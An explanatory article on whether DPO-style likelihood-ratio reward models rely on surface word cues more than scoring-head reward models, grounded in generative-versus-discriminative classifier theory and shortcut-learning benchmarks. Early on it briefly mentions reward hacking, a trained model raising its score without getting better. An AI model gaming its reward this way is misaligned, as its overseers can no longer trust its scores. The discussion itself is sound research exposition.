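# Do likelihood-ratio rewards rely on surface features more than dedicated scoring heads do?

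## Two ways to score a response with a language model

A preference judge, or reward model, is a language model that scores responses and should give higher scores to the ones people would prefer. It learns from preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person or another model chose. Developers use the judge to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several draft answers, or to filter training data.

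Developers score responses with a language model in two main ways. The first is to add a small scoring component to the model and train it to output a score. The second is to compute the score from the probabilities that the model gives to the words of the response. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method for training chatbots on preference pairs, takes the second approach. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argued that models that score this way rely more on superficial features, such as which particular words appear, than models with a scoring component do.

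If that is right, it matters for anyone who optimizes against such a judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls generalization "the central risk" of learning from preferences, because training can push a model toward responses that the preference data never covered. On those responses, the model may raise its score without getting better, which is known as reward hacking. The old statistical distinction between generative and discriminative classifiers also seems to predict the problem, but whether it does depends on details of how the two scores work.

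### One preference pair

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used a very simple kind of response pair. The prompt x asks a language model whether it agrees with some statement. The chosen response y⁺ is "In my view, the answer is yes" and the rejected response y⁻ is "My judgement: no".

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it turns the tokens so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h. It then multiplies h by a matrix to get one number for every token in the vocabulary, and converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

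To learn from the pair, a judge also needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of a response, the probability that people choose y⁺ over y⁻ is

σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training pairs. Minimizing it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two scores. When the scores are equal, the loss on the pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

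The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 points to both doesn't change it, so preference pairs can't determine the absolute level of the scores for any given prompt, a property that DPO depends on.

### The scoring-head judge

A scoring-head judge runs the prompt and the response through the language model, takes the hidden representation at the end, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights u, called the head:

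r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Papers call this an explicit reward model, or EX-RM. Real hidden representations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If u = (1.5, 0.5, 0.2) and the hidden representation of the prompt followed by "My judgement: no" is (−0.6, 0.3, 1.0), the score is −0.90 + 0.15 + 0.20 = −0.55. If the chosen response has the representation (0.9, −0.4, 1.1), its score is 1.37. The gap is 1.92, so the judge gives the chosen response an 87% chance of winning, and the loss on this pair is 0.14.

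The score depends on the words of the response only through the hidden representation h, so two responses with different words but nearly the same h get nearly the same score.

### The likelihood-ratio judge

A likelihood-ratio judge compares two language models. One is the model in training, π. The other is a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is normally a copy of π from before training began. The score is

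r(x, y) = β ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where β is a positive constant that the developer picks. A response scores above zero if training has made it more probable, and below zero if training has made it less probable. Papers call this an implicit reward model, or IM-RM.

It is not obvious why a ratio of probabilities should measure quality. The reason comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to find a policy (the language model seen as a generator of responses) that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model. For a single prompt, the policy should maximize

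E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over the same responses. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, so β controls how strongly π is penalized for differing from π_ref.

The best policy has a neat closed form. Take each reference probability, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by whatever makes the total come to one:

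π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The normalizer Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over every possible response y. To see that this policy is optimal, solve the equation for r and put the result into the goal. The goal becomes

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is at its highest, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt.

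Solving for the reward also gives

r(x, y) = β ln [ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, so the β ln Z(x) terms cancel in the difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this difference, so DPO drops Z(x), replaces π_opt with the model being trained, and minimizes the loss on the log-ratios. Dropping Z(x) means that scores for different prompts aren't comparable, because each prompt has its own missing constant.

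Now the same response again, with made-up probabilities. Suppose "My judgement: no" splits into four tokens:

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| judgement | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.51 |
| : | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| no | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Whole response | 0.0004 | 0.000054 | −2.00 |

With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the score is −0.20. If training has also made the chosen response 20 times more probable, its score is 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30. The gap between the scores is then 0.50, so the judge gives the chosen response a 62% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.47. With β = 0.01, the value in Razin and colleagues' main experiments, the same probabilities would give a gap of only 0.05, so the model would have to change its probabilities much more to reduce the loss by the same amount.

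The table also shows why the likelihood-ratio score might rely on surface features. The score is a sum with one term per token, as *Se-DPO* (2026) points out in proposing to weight those terms. In this invented case, "My" contributes as much as "no", although only "no" carries the answer. The loss depends only on the total, so it doesn't favor putting the difference on the word that matters. The scoring head can also rely on surface features, because a hidden representation carries information about length and phrasing as well as meaning, and the weights in u can pick up any of it.

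In principle, a likelihood-ratio judge can produce every ranking that a scoring-head judge can, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Subtracting β ln Z(x) from any reward function doesn't change how it ranks the responses to each prompt, and the result is β times the log-ratio of two probability distributions. Rafailov and colleagues proved a general version of this. So if a likelihood-ratio judge relies more on surface features, the cause must be something about what a finite model learns from finite data, not the formula itself. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about trained policies. The equivalence between DPO and the older two-stage method assumes that the models are flexible enough to represent the true reward and the best policy, and in practice they often aren't.

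### What differs and what can stay the same

If both judges start from the same language model, train on the same pairs and minimize the same loss, only the scoring rule differs, and an experiment can isolate its effect. Razin and colleagues compared them this way and checked that both reached about the same training loss and accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) did much the same in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* with two small Pythia models, keeping the optimizer, learning rate and batch size fixed.

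Outside controlled experiments, the models being compared usually differ in more than how they compute a score. Shi and colleagues give the example of an earlier project in which the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well preference judges handle varied preferences, tests a publicly available DPO model alongside several purpose-built reward models. The comparison is useful to someone choosing a judge, but those models also differ in their training, so a gap in their results is weak evidence about the scoring rule.

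Even in a clean experiment, "only the scoring rule differs" covers a fair amount:

- The likelihood-ratio judge uses the hidden representation at every position in the response, while the standard scoring head uses only the last one.
- It needs a second model, the reference, to compute a score.
- Its final step is much bigger. As Zhang and colleagues note, a scoring head has one weight for each entry of the hidden representation, whereas the matrix that produces token probabilities has that many weights for every token in the vocabulary. With 4,096 entries and 128,000 tokens, that is 4,096 weights against about 524 million.
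- It is still a text generator. Raising the score of a response means raising the probability that the model will write it.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers split the log-ratio into rewards for individual tokens or steps, which gives them feedback on the intermediate steps of a solution when their labels cover only its final outcome. A scoring head can also grade unfinished responses if the developer applies it at intermediate positions.

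### Measuring reliance on surface features

A surface feature is a property of wording, length or format that can change without changing what a response says or how good it is. A surface feature that involves particular words is a lexical cue. The agree-or-disagree experiment happens to contain an obvious one, in the four chosen and four rejected responses that Razin and colleagues wrote by hand. Every chosen response opens with "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is", and every rejected one opens with "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:". A judge could get every training pair right from the first word, without reading the answer.

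The usual measure of a judge is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. A tie counts as half. Guessing therefore gives an accuracy of 0.5, and so does a likelihood-ratio judge before any training, because π and π_ref are then identical and every response scores zero. An accuracy well below 0.5 means that the judge favors the rejected response more often than the chosen one.

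Ranking accuracy on familiar data can't show what a judge relies on. If the first word and the answer always agree, a judge that uses either one ranks every response correctly. Researchers change the test data to separate the two.

In a token-level shift, the responses keep their meaning but use different words. The example pair might become "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". A judge that marks down anything opening with "My" or "Considering" would now get the pair wrong. Razin and colleagues also built larger tests of this kind from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about chatbot answers. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase each response with as little word overlap as possible, and also made French and Spanish versions. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. A second model flagged 9 of the full 400 as doubtful. The paraphrases therefore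 seem to mostly preserve meaning, but they can still change an answer's length or tone, and people may care about tone.

In a domain shift, the test data move to another subject or task, for example from chat to mathematics or code. This changes both the wording and what makes an answer good. A judge can therefore fail this test because it can't evaluate code, even if it doesn't rely on surface features.

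The line between the two shifts depends on the training data and isn't always sharp. Razin and colleagues trained judges on one set of mathematics problems and counted a different mathematics benchmark as a token-level shift. They used the term more loosely, because the solutions in the second set are not paraphrases of those in the first.

### Three meanings of "generative"

Ng and Jordan (2001) give the standard definitions in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. A generative classifier learns a model of the inputs and labels together. A generative spam filter, for example, learns what spam looks like, what ordinary mail looks like and how common each one is. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label for a new input. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, or a direct map from inputs to labels, without needing to model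 the inputs themselves.

In that definition, "generative" describes a way of fitting a model. Ng and Jordan stress that the same family of models can be fitted generatively or discriminatively, so a model isn't necessarily generative just because its formula contains probabilities.

People who work on preference judges also use "generative" to describe how a judge computes its score. The likelihood-ratio judge is generative in this sense because its score comes from the probability of generating the response.

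A language model can score a response by giving a verdict in words. It receives the prompt, the response and a question such as whether the answer is correct, and the score can be the probability that it answers "Yes". Razin and colleagues call this an explicit generative reward model, even though the score does not depend on how probable the response is.

DPO fits only one of these meanings. Its score is computed from the probability of generating a response, but the Bradley–Terry loss trains the model to predict which of two given responses people chose, and the model never generates a verdict. A theorem about classifiers that learn to model their inputs may therefore not apply to DPO.

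## What theory says about generative and discriminative classifiers

The best-known theory compares a generative and a discriminative classifier from the same family of probability models p(x, c), where x now stands for everything the classifier sees and c for the label. Ng and Jordan call them a generative-discriminative pair. The generative classifier uses the parameters that make the training inputs and labels jointly most probable. The discriminative classifier uses the parameters that make the training labels most probable given the inputs, or those that give the fewest errors on the training set.

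At the time, most researchers thought the discriminative classifier was almost always the better choice. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had argued that it is better to solve the classification problem directly than to solve a harder problem along the way.

Their main pair is naive Bayes and logistic regression. Take the spam filter again, now with n yes-or-no features, each of which records whether a certain word appears in a message. Naive Bayes counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. It then treats the words as independent of each other within each class, which is the naive part, and adds up the evidence:

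log-odds of spam = ln [ p(spam) / p(ordinary) ] + Σ ln [ p(xᵢ|spam) / p(xᵢ|ordinary) ]

Each term in the sum has one value if word i appears and another if it doesn't. The log-odds are therefore a constant plus a weight for every word in the message. Logistic regression has the same form, but it fits all the weights together to predict the labels, while naive Bayes computes each weight from that word's counts alone.

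### Why naive Bayes can need fewer examples

Ng and Jordan proved that, with unlimited data, the error rate of logistic regression is no higher than that of naive Bayes. Both are linear classifiers, and discriminative training converges to the best linear classifier, so naive Bayes can't do better. Their proof applies to a version of logistic regression that minimizes classification errors directly. They treated the usual version, which minimizes a smooth loss, as an approximation.

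The tradeoff is that logistic regression needs more training data. With n features and m training examples, its error exceeds its eventual level by at most on the order of √( (n/m) log(m/n) ), so m has to grow in proportion to n to keep this bound fixed. The result follows from Vapnik's general bounds, which depend on how flexible a family of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, flexibility grows in proportion to the number of features. In the worst case, the number of examples logistic regression needs does grow in proportion to n.

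With a vocabulary of n words, naive Bayes can get close to the error it would have with unlimited data after only on the order of log n examples. The first step of the proof is to bound the error in its 2n word frequencies, one per word and class. If naive Bayes estimates a frequency from k examples, the chance of missing by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²k), so the chance that any of the 2n estimates misses by that much is at most 4n exp(−2ε²k). Because this bound shrinks exponentially in k, a small increase in k makes up for a huge increase in n. To get every frequency within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, 450 examples of each class are enough for 100 words, and 680 for 10,000 words.

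Good estimates can still give bad predictions, because the classifier adds up n terms and their errors can add up too. The second step therefore assumes that a fixed fraction of the words are informative, meaning that their frequencies in the two classes differ by at least some fixed amount. The log-odds then also grow in proportion to n, so the accumulated error rarely changes their sign, and the classifier makes nearly the same predictions as it would with unlimited data.

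The result depends on some conditions that real data may not meet:

- Both classes have to be reasonably common, and every feature's frequency has to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Most words in a language are rare, so this is a demanding condition for text.
- Many features have to be informative. A handful of good ones among thousands of useless ones isn't enough for the proof.
- The log-odds must not often land near zero. If the features are independent within each class, the chance of that falls exponentially as n grows. If they are strongly dependent, the variance of the sum can grow as fast as n², and the bound can become too loose to help.

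Naive Bayes may thus be more accurate than logistic regression on small training sets and less accurate on large ones. Ng and Jordan called these two regimes and looked for them in 15 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. They averaged each result over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. In most datasets, logistic regression overtook naive Bayes as the training set grew, as predicted. In a few it never caught up, which they attributed mainly to the datasets being too small.

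### A cue that naive Bayes counts three times

Suppose the phrase "In my view" appears in 60% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones, both kinds of response are equally common, and the tokens "In", "my" and "view" never appear separately. When the phrase is present, the true odds that the response is preferred are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. Naive Bayes treats the three tokens as independent evidence and multiplies 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 to get odds of 3.375, a probability of 77%.

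If the phrase were the only evidence, naive Bayes would be overconfident but would still pick the more likely label. It can pick the less likely label when stronger evidence conflicts with the phrase. Suppose a second feature records whether the response answers the question. This is true of 70% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones, and it is independent of the phrase within each class.

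| "In my view" | Answers the question | True chance of being preferred | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 89% |
| Yes | No | 39% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 61% | 41% |
| No | No | 22% | 11% |

In the two middle rows, where the features disagree, naive Bayes predicts the label indicated by the phrase. Its predictions therefore match the phrase in every case, giving an error rate of 40%. Using the better feature instead would give an error rate of 30%. More data won't reduce this difference, because its estimated frequencies are already correct.

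Logistic regression does close it. It can reproduce the true odds exactly by giving the three tokens weights that total ln 2.25, or 0.81, whereas the naive Bayes weights total 2.43. The data don't determine how to divide the 0.81 among the tokens. Putting it all on "view" or putting 0.27 on each token would give identical predictions on the training data, but different scores for a new response that contained only "my".

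Logistic regression still uses the phrase "In my view". It gives the phrase the weight that fits the training data, so it will keep rewarding the phrase even where people don't care about it. The error in naive Bayes comes from assuming that words are independent, which generative training doesn't require. A generative model that treated "In my view" as a single unit would get the odds right, and deep generative classifiers can learn this kind of dependence.

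Naive Bayes computes a log-ratio for each feature and gives every log-ratio a weight of one. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) introduces a hybrid, Smart Bayes, that keeps the log-ratios but learns their weights by logistic regression. In the example, weights of a third each would fix the overcounting. Smart Bayes often beat both naive Bayes and logistic regression in simulations and on seven real datasets, six of which came from Ng and Jordan's study.

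### Efficiency when the generative model is right

The generative model in the phrase example is deliberately wrong. Efron (1975) studied the opposite case, where the generative model is right. He assumed that the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method, estimates the means and the matrix and calculates the boundary between the classes from them. Logistic regression estimates only the boundary. Both methods converge to the best possible classifier, so they can differ only in how quickly they converge.

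Efron compared their excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. For both methods it shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the training set grows. The relative efficiency of logistic regression is the excess error of discriminant analysis divided by its own, so an efficiency of 0.5 means that it needs twice as many examples to do as well. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reproduce his figures for two equally common classes:

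| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed, relative to discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 |

Logistic regression loses almost nothing by ignoring how the inputs are distributed when the classes overlap a lot, but it loses a great deal when they are far apart, because it learns mostly from examples near the boundary and there are then few of them. Discriminant analysis learns from every example, since each one helps to locate a mean. Efron estimated that logistic regression is typically between a half and two thirds as efficient as discriminant analysis. These results are for very large samples, but Lee and Wang simulated training sets of 50 to 1,000 examples with five features and found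 that the methods ranked as the theory predicts.

Needing two or three times as many examples is a much smaller disadvantage than needing n where the other method needs log n. Ng and Jordan explained the difference. Discriminant analysis has to estimate the full covariance matrix, which includes how each feature varies with every other. It also has to invert that matrix, which is impossible with fewer than about n examples. Naive Bayes, the generative classifier they used, ignores those relationships between features. This simplification lets it learn quickly but also makes it count "In my view" three times.

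Even in the Gaussian case, a classifier can gain efficiency without modeling more of the data. Lee and Wang also tested a variant of the support vector machine, a discriminative method that fits a boundary with a wide margin and doesn't model probabilities. With a squared loss, its efficiency at a distance of 3 was 0.678, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.641.

### Variance and misspecification

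Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, gave a more general account of what each kind of training gains and loses. They considered models of the form

p(x, c) = exp( θ · φ(x, c) − A(θ) )

where φ is a list of features of the input and label together, θ holds their weights, and A(θ) makes the probabilities total one. Generative training raises the probability of each observed pair (x, c) at the expense of every other combination of input and label. Discriminative training raises the probability of the observed label at the expense of other labels for the same input.

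How much the data reveal about θ depends on how much the features vary among the alternatives. If φ hardly changes from one alternative to the next, then many values of θ fit about equally well. For generative training, the relevant quantity is the total variance of φ. For discriminative training, it is the average variance of φ once the input is fixed. A standard identity connects them:

var(φ) = E[ var(φ|x) ] + var( E[φ|x] )

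The last term can't be negative, so the generative quantity is at least as large. If the model is correct, the variance of the estimated weights is the inverse of this quantity, divided by m. Generative training therefore gives estimates that are at least as precise, and usually more precise.

Liang and Jordan illustrate this with a model small enough to work out by hand. The input x and the label c are each 0 or 1. One feature marks the combination x = 0, c = 1, and the other marks x = 1, c = 1. In the true distribution, all four combinations of x and c are equally likely. Log loss is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the right label. On average, it exceeds the best achievable value by about 0.75/m with generative training and 1/m with discriminative training.

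The advantage arises because the model has no feature that distinguishes x = 0, c = 0 from x = 1, c = 0, and so gives them equal probability. If inputs with x = 1 are common, the model can fit this only by making x = 1, c = 1 more likely. The inputs alone therefore provide evidence about the weights, which only generative training uses.

The assumption is false if, for example, x is 1 in 80% of cases and the label is a fair coin toss regardless of the input. The correct prediction is then always 50%. Generative training matches the true frequencies of the two features, which are 10% and 40%, and splits the remaining 50% equally. It therefore predicts label 1 with probability 0.40/0.65 = 62% when x is 1, and 0.10/0.35 = 29% when x is 0. These predictions are wrong because differences in how common the inputs are have affected the predicted labels. Discriminative training ignores how common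 the inputs are and predicts 50% for both.

That is an example of misspecification, where no setting of the parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Liang and Jordan showed that, in general, a misspecified generative classifier converges to weights that are worse for prediction, and its loss approaches its limit more slowly, at a rate of 1/√m instead of 1/m.

With either kind of training, the estimated weights differ from their limiting values by an amount δ of about 1/√m. Discriminative training minimizes the same log loss that the test measures, so its limiting weights are at the minimum of that loss, where the slope is zero and an error of δ raises the loss by only about δ². Generative training on a wrong model converges to weights away from that minimum, where an error of δ changes the loss in proportion to δ, so its loss approaches its limit more slowly.

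These results apply to very large training sets. Liang and Jordan pointed out that this is a weakness, because in the limit even a tiny misspecification determines which method does better. With a nearly correct model and a moderate amount of data, they would still expect generative training to do better. The theory gives no threshold for "nearly correct", which is what practitioners would most like to know.

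They also compared both kinds of training on a real task, labeling each word in *Wall Street Journal* sentences as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The model had about 2 million features but considered only each word and the label next to it, which is far too simple to describe real English. Trained on 38,000 sentences, the generative version got 93.5% of the labels right and the discriminative version got 95.6%. They then used the fitted generative model to generate artificial sentences, so the model's assumptions were true of the new data. On these sentences, generative training did better, with 89.8% of labels right compared with 87.9% for discriminative training.

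The theory predicts the reversal, but the artificial experiment used only 1,000 training sentences. Generative training may have performed better partly because the training set was small, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the model being correct.

### How reliable are the two regimes?

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, doubted that the crossover is as dependable as Ng and Jordan suggested. They repeated the 15 experiments and found the crossover in all eight continuous datasets but only three of the seven discrete ones. The four datasets without it had 24 to 277 usable examples. In one of them, a dataset of DNA sequences, coding the 57 features as yes-or-no variables produced 171 variables for 106 examples, so logistic regression had more weights to learn than examples. On the whole, these failures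 fit Ng and Jordan's explanation that the datasets were too small.

For their simulations, they generated 16 datasets with two features each, varying the shape of the distributions and whether the features were correlated. When the data fitted the generative model's assumptions, the generative method did best at every training size they tried. When the data were strongly skewed, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing evidence that the generative method learned faster. These results agree well with Liang and Jordan, in that performance depends on whether the model is right as well as on how much data there is. The simulations provide little evidence about the difference between n and log n, because that difference is very small with two features.

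Xue and Titterington also raised a stronger objection, to the pairing of naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class, and logistic regression doesn't. Discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix doesn't assume this either and also produces a linear boundary, so it is at least as good a generative counterpart to logistic regression. When they used it instead, the crossover appeared in six of the eight continuous datasets, and they judged the evidence weaker. The full-covariance version did worse on small training sets than the version that ignores correlations, but better on large ones.

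Naive Bayes and logistic regression are a valid pair by Ng and Jordan's definition, since a naive Bayes model can produce any set of logistic regression weights. But logistic regression can also be paired with other generative models, which learn at different speeds. Liang and Jordan reached a similar view from the proof. The log n result depends on naive Bayes estimating each feature's frequencies separately, with a simple formula. Many generative models can't do that, so the result isn't a general property of generative training.

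The first theorem covers only classifiers from a shared family, and the choice of software can determine whether naive Bayes and logistic regression meet that condition. Terner and colleagues used a version of naive Bayes that lets each class have its own density for each feature, so its boundary can curve. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their simulations with normally distributed data, in which naive Bayes seemed to have a lower error than logistic regression even on large training sets.

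### Many classes and pretrained features

The early experiments used small tabular datasets with hand-chosen features. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) brought the comparison closer to current practice. It proved that with any fixed number of classes, naive Bayes still needs on the order of log n examples and logistic regression on the order of n.

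They also removed the gap in the original proof by analyzing the smooth logistic loss that people minimize in practice. They proved that if a classifier's logistic loss is close to the best that a linear classifier can reach, then its error rate is close to the best too. The proof requires that a linear classifier can come near the lowest logistic loss that any classifier could reach. They couldn't check this directly, but argued from earlier theory that features from a well-trained network should allow it.

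In the experiments, they fitted both classifiers to features from seven frozen, pretrained vision models, using two standard sets of labeled photographs, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 comparisons, but it beat logistic regression on small training sets in only about half of them, mostly with models trained on labeled images or on images paired with text. With models trained on images alone, it usually quickly reached an error rate that logistic regression had already beaten.

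Zheng and colleagues suggested that supervised pretraining produces features that vary more within each class and separate the classes better. In their theory, both properties speed up naive Bayes. Their measurements support this only loosely. Features from SimMIM, a model that learned from images alone, varied the most within each class, yet naive Bayes never outperformed logistic regression with them on either dataset. Zheng and colleagues also used the full training data to tune logistic regression's regularization, which discourages large weights. A setting that suits 50,000 photographs may be too weak for 50, so this choice could partly explain why naive Bayes led when there were few training examples.

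Training only the head of a scoring-head judge is close to fitting logistic regression on frozen features. No preference judge matches the generative classifier in these experiments as closely. That classifier models the values of features that a network has already computed, whereas a likelihood-ratio judge uses the probabilities of the words.

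## How modern generative classifiers treat misleading cues

A generative classifier can also model the words themselves, and modern language models have made this practical. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests generative classifiers on data where a cue that predicts the label in training becomes unreliable at test time. Relying on such a cue is called a shortcut. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, very few of the men are blond, so a classifier meant to detect blond hair can do well by detecting women.

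Their method for text changes a single token. A language model normally starts every text with a token that only marks the beginning. Li and colleagues replaced it with a class token, for example one for toxic comments and another for ordinary ones, and trained the model to predict all the words that follow. To classify a new text x, they ran the model once with each class token c and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

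ln p(x|c) = Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

The classifier picks the class with the highest total, which is Bayes' rule for equally common classes. With two classes, the gap between the totals is the log of a probability ratio, with one term per token, much like the score of a likelihood-ratio judge. Naive Bayes counts "In my view" as three separate pieces of evidence, but this classifier doesn't have to. If "my" and "view" always follow "In", they are nearly certain under both class tokens, and only "In" adds much to the gap.

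Li and colleagues classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. These models don't give an exact probability, so the classifier picks the label that lets the model predict the noise most accurately.

### Five benchmarks

The table compares the generative classifiers with classifiers trained by standard discriminative methods. "Familiar" is accuracy on data like the training data. "Hard" is accuracy on a new domain, on the group of examples where the classifier does worst, or both.

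| Benchmark | What makes the hard test hard | Standard training: familiar / hard | Generative: familiar / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds against an unusual background | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | Hair color that is rare for the person's gender | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
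| CivilComments | Toxic or ordinary comments about particular identities | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on every hard test. It also beat three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts, though sometimes narrowly. On CelebA, balancing the classes in training gave 68.9%, half a point less than the generative classifier.

CivilComments is the only text benchmark of the five, so it matters most for preference judges. It contains 450,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that researchers split the comments by identity and toxicity into 16 groups and report the lowest group accuracy. A classifier that treats mentions of an identity as a sign of toxicity should do badly on non-toxic comments that mention it.

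Here the generative classifier scored 8 points higher than the discriminative classifier on the worst group but almost 11 points lower overall. The two also differed in architecture, since the discriminative classifier was an encoder that reads the whole comment at once. When Li and colleagues trained the same left-to-right model both ways, discriminative training got 91.4% overall but only 35.7% on the worst group, 26 points below generative training. The 26-point gap is better evidence about the effect of the training objective, while the 8-point gap is closer to what someone would gain by switching from the usual design.

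### Why modeling the whole text might help

Li and colleagues suggest that a discriminative classifier stops learning too early. The gradient of its loss on an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. If a shortcut already yields 99% confidence, the gradient from that example falls to about a hundredth of its maximum, and the model learns little more from it about toxicity. A generative classifier still has to predict all the other words in the example.

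"Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions" measured gradients on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the gradient on majority examples quickly vanished, while the gradient on minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two stayed similar and even grew slightly. This fits the paper's explanation that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts because they model all the features of the input. But it's weak evidence on its own, because a generative model can always improve its predictions of spelling or grammar, so a large gradient doesn't show that it is learning anything about toxicity.

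In a second experiment, Li and colleagues moved the class token to the end, so that the model learned to predict the comment without being given its label, and then to predict the label. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, no better than with discriminative training alone. Learning to model the text therefore helped only when the model was given the label while predicting the words.

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found something similar with images in *Chroma-VAE*. They pasted a small blue square onto about 90% of the blond photographs in CelebA. They trained a network to compress each photograph, reconstruct it, and predict hair color from part of the compressed code. That part mostly encoded the square, even though the network also had to reconstruct the face. To avoid relying on the square, they trained a second classifier on the rest of the code.

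### A Gaussian example

Li and colleagues also built an artificial dataset to find out when generative training helps. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of features:

- The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation s.
- The cue equals y times a scale B in 90% of examples, and has the opposite sign in the other 10%.
- About a thousand noise features have nothing to do with the label.

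One study compared linear discriminant analysis, the generative method that Efron studied, with logistic regression. Its features were uncorrelated within each class, so discriminant analysis weights each feature by the difference between its two class means divided by its variance within a class.

With B = 1 and s = 0.15, the core feature has class means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 0.0225, so its weight is 2/0.0225 = 88.9. The mean of the cue is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when y is +1 and −0.8 when y is −1. The cue is always +1 or −1, so its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and its weight is 1.6/0.36 = 4.44, which is 0.05 times the core feature's weight. When the cue misleads, the classifier gets the label wrong only if the core feature is more than six standard deviations from its mean.

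When s is 0.6, the cue's weight is still 4.44, but the core feature's weight falls to 2/0.36 = 5.56, so the ratio of the cue's weight to the core feature's rises to 0.8. For an example with y = +1 and a misleading cue, the prediction is wrong whenever the core feature is below 0.8, which happens 37% of the time.

With unlimited data, logistic regression would use the cue less than discriminant analysis does. The true log-odds from the cue are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, about half the weight that discriminant analysis gives it. Discriminant analysis treats the cue as normally distributed although it has only two values, so this is another case of misspecification.

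| Standard deviation of the core feature | Classifier, with unlimited data | Cue weight / core weight | Error overall | Error when the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Discriminant analysis | 0.05 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.15 | Logistic regression | 0.02 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.6 | Discriminant analysis | 0.80 | 3.8% | 37% |
| 0.6 | Logistic regression | 0.40 | 2.5% | 16% |

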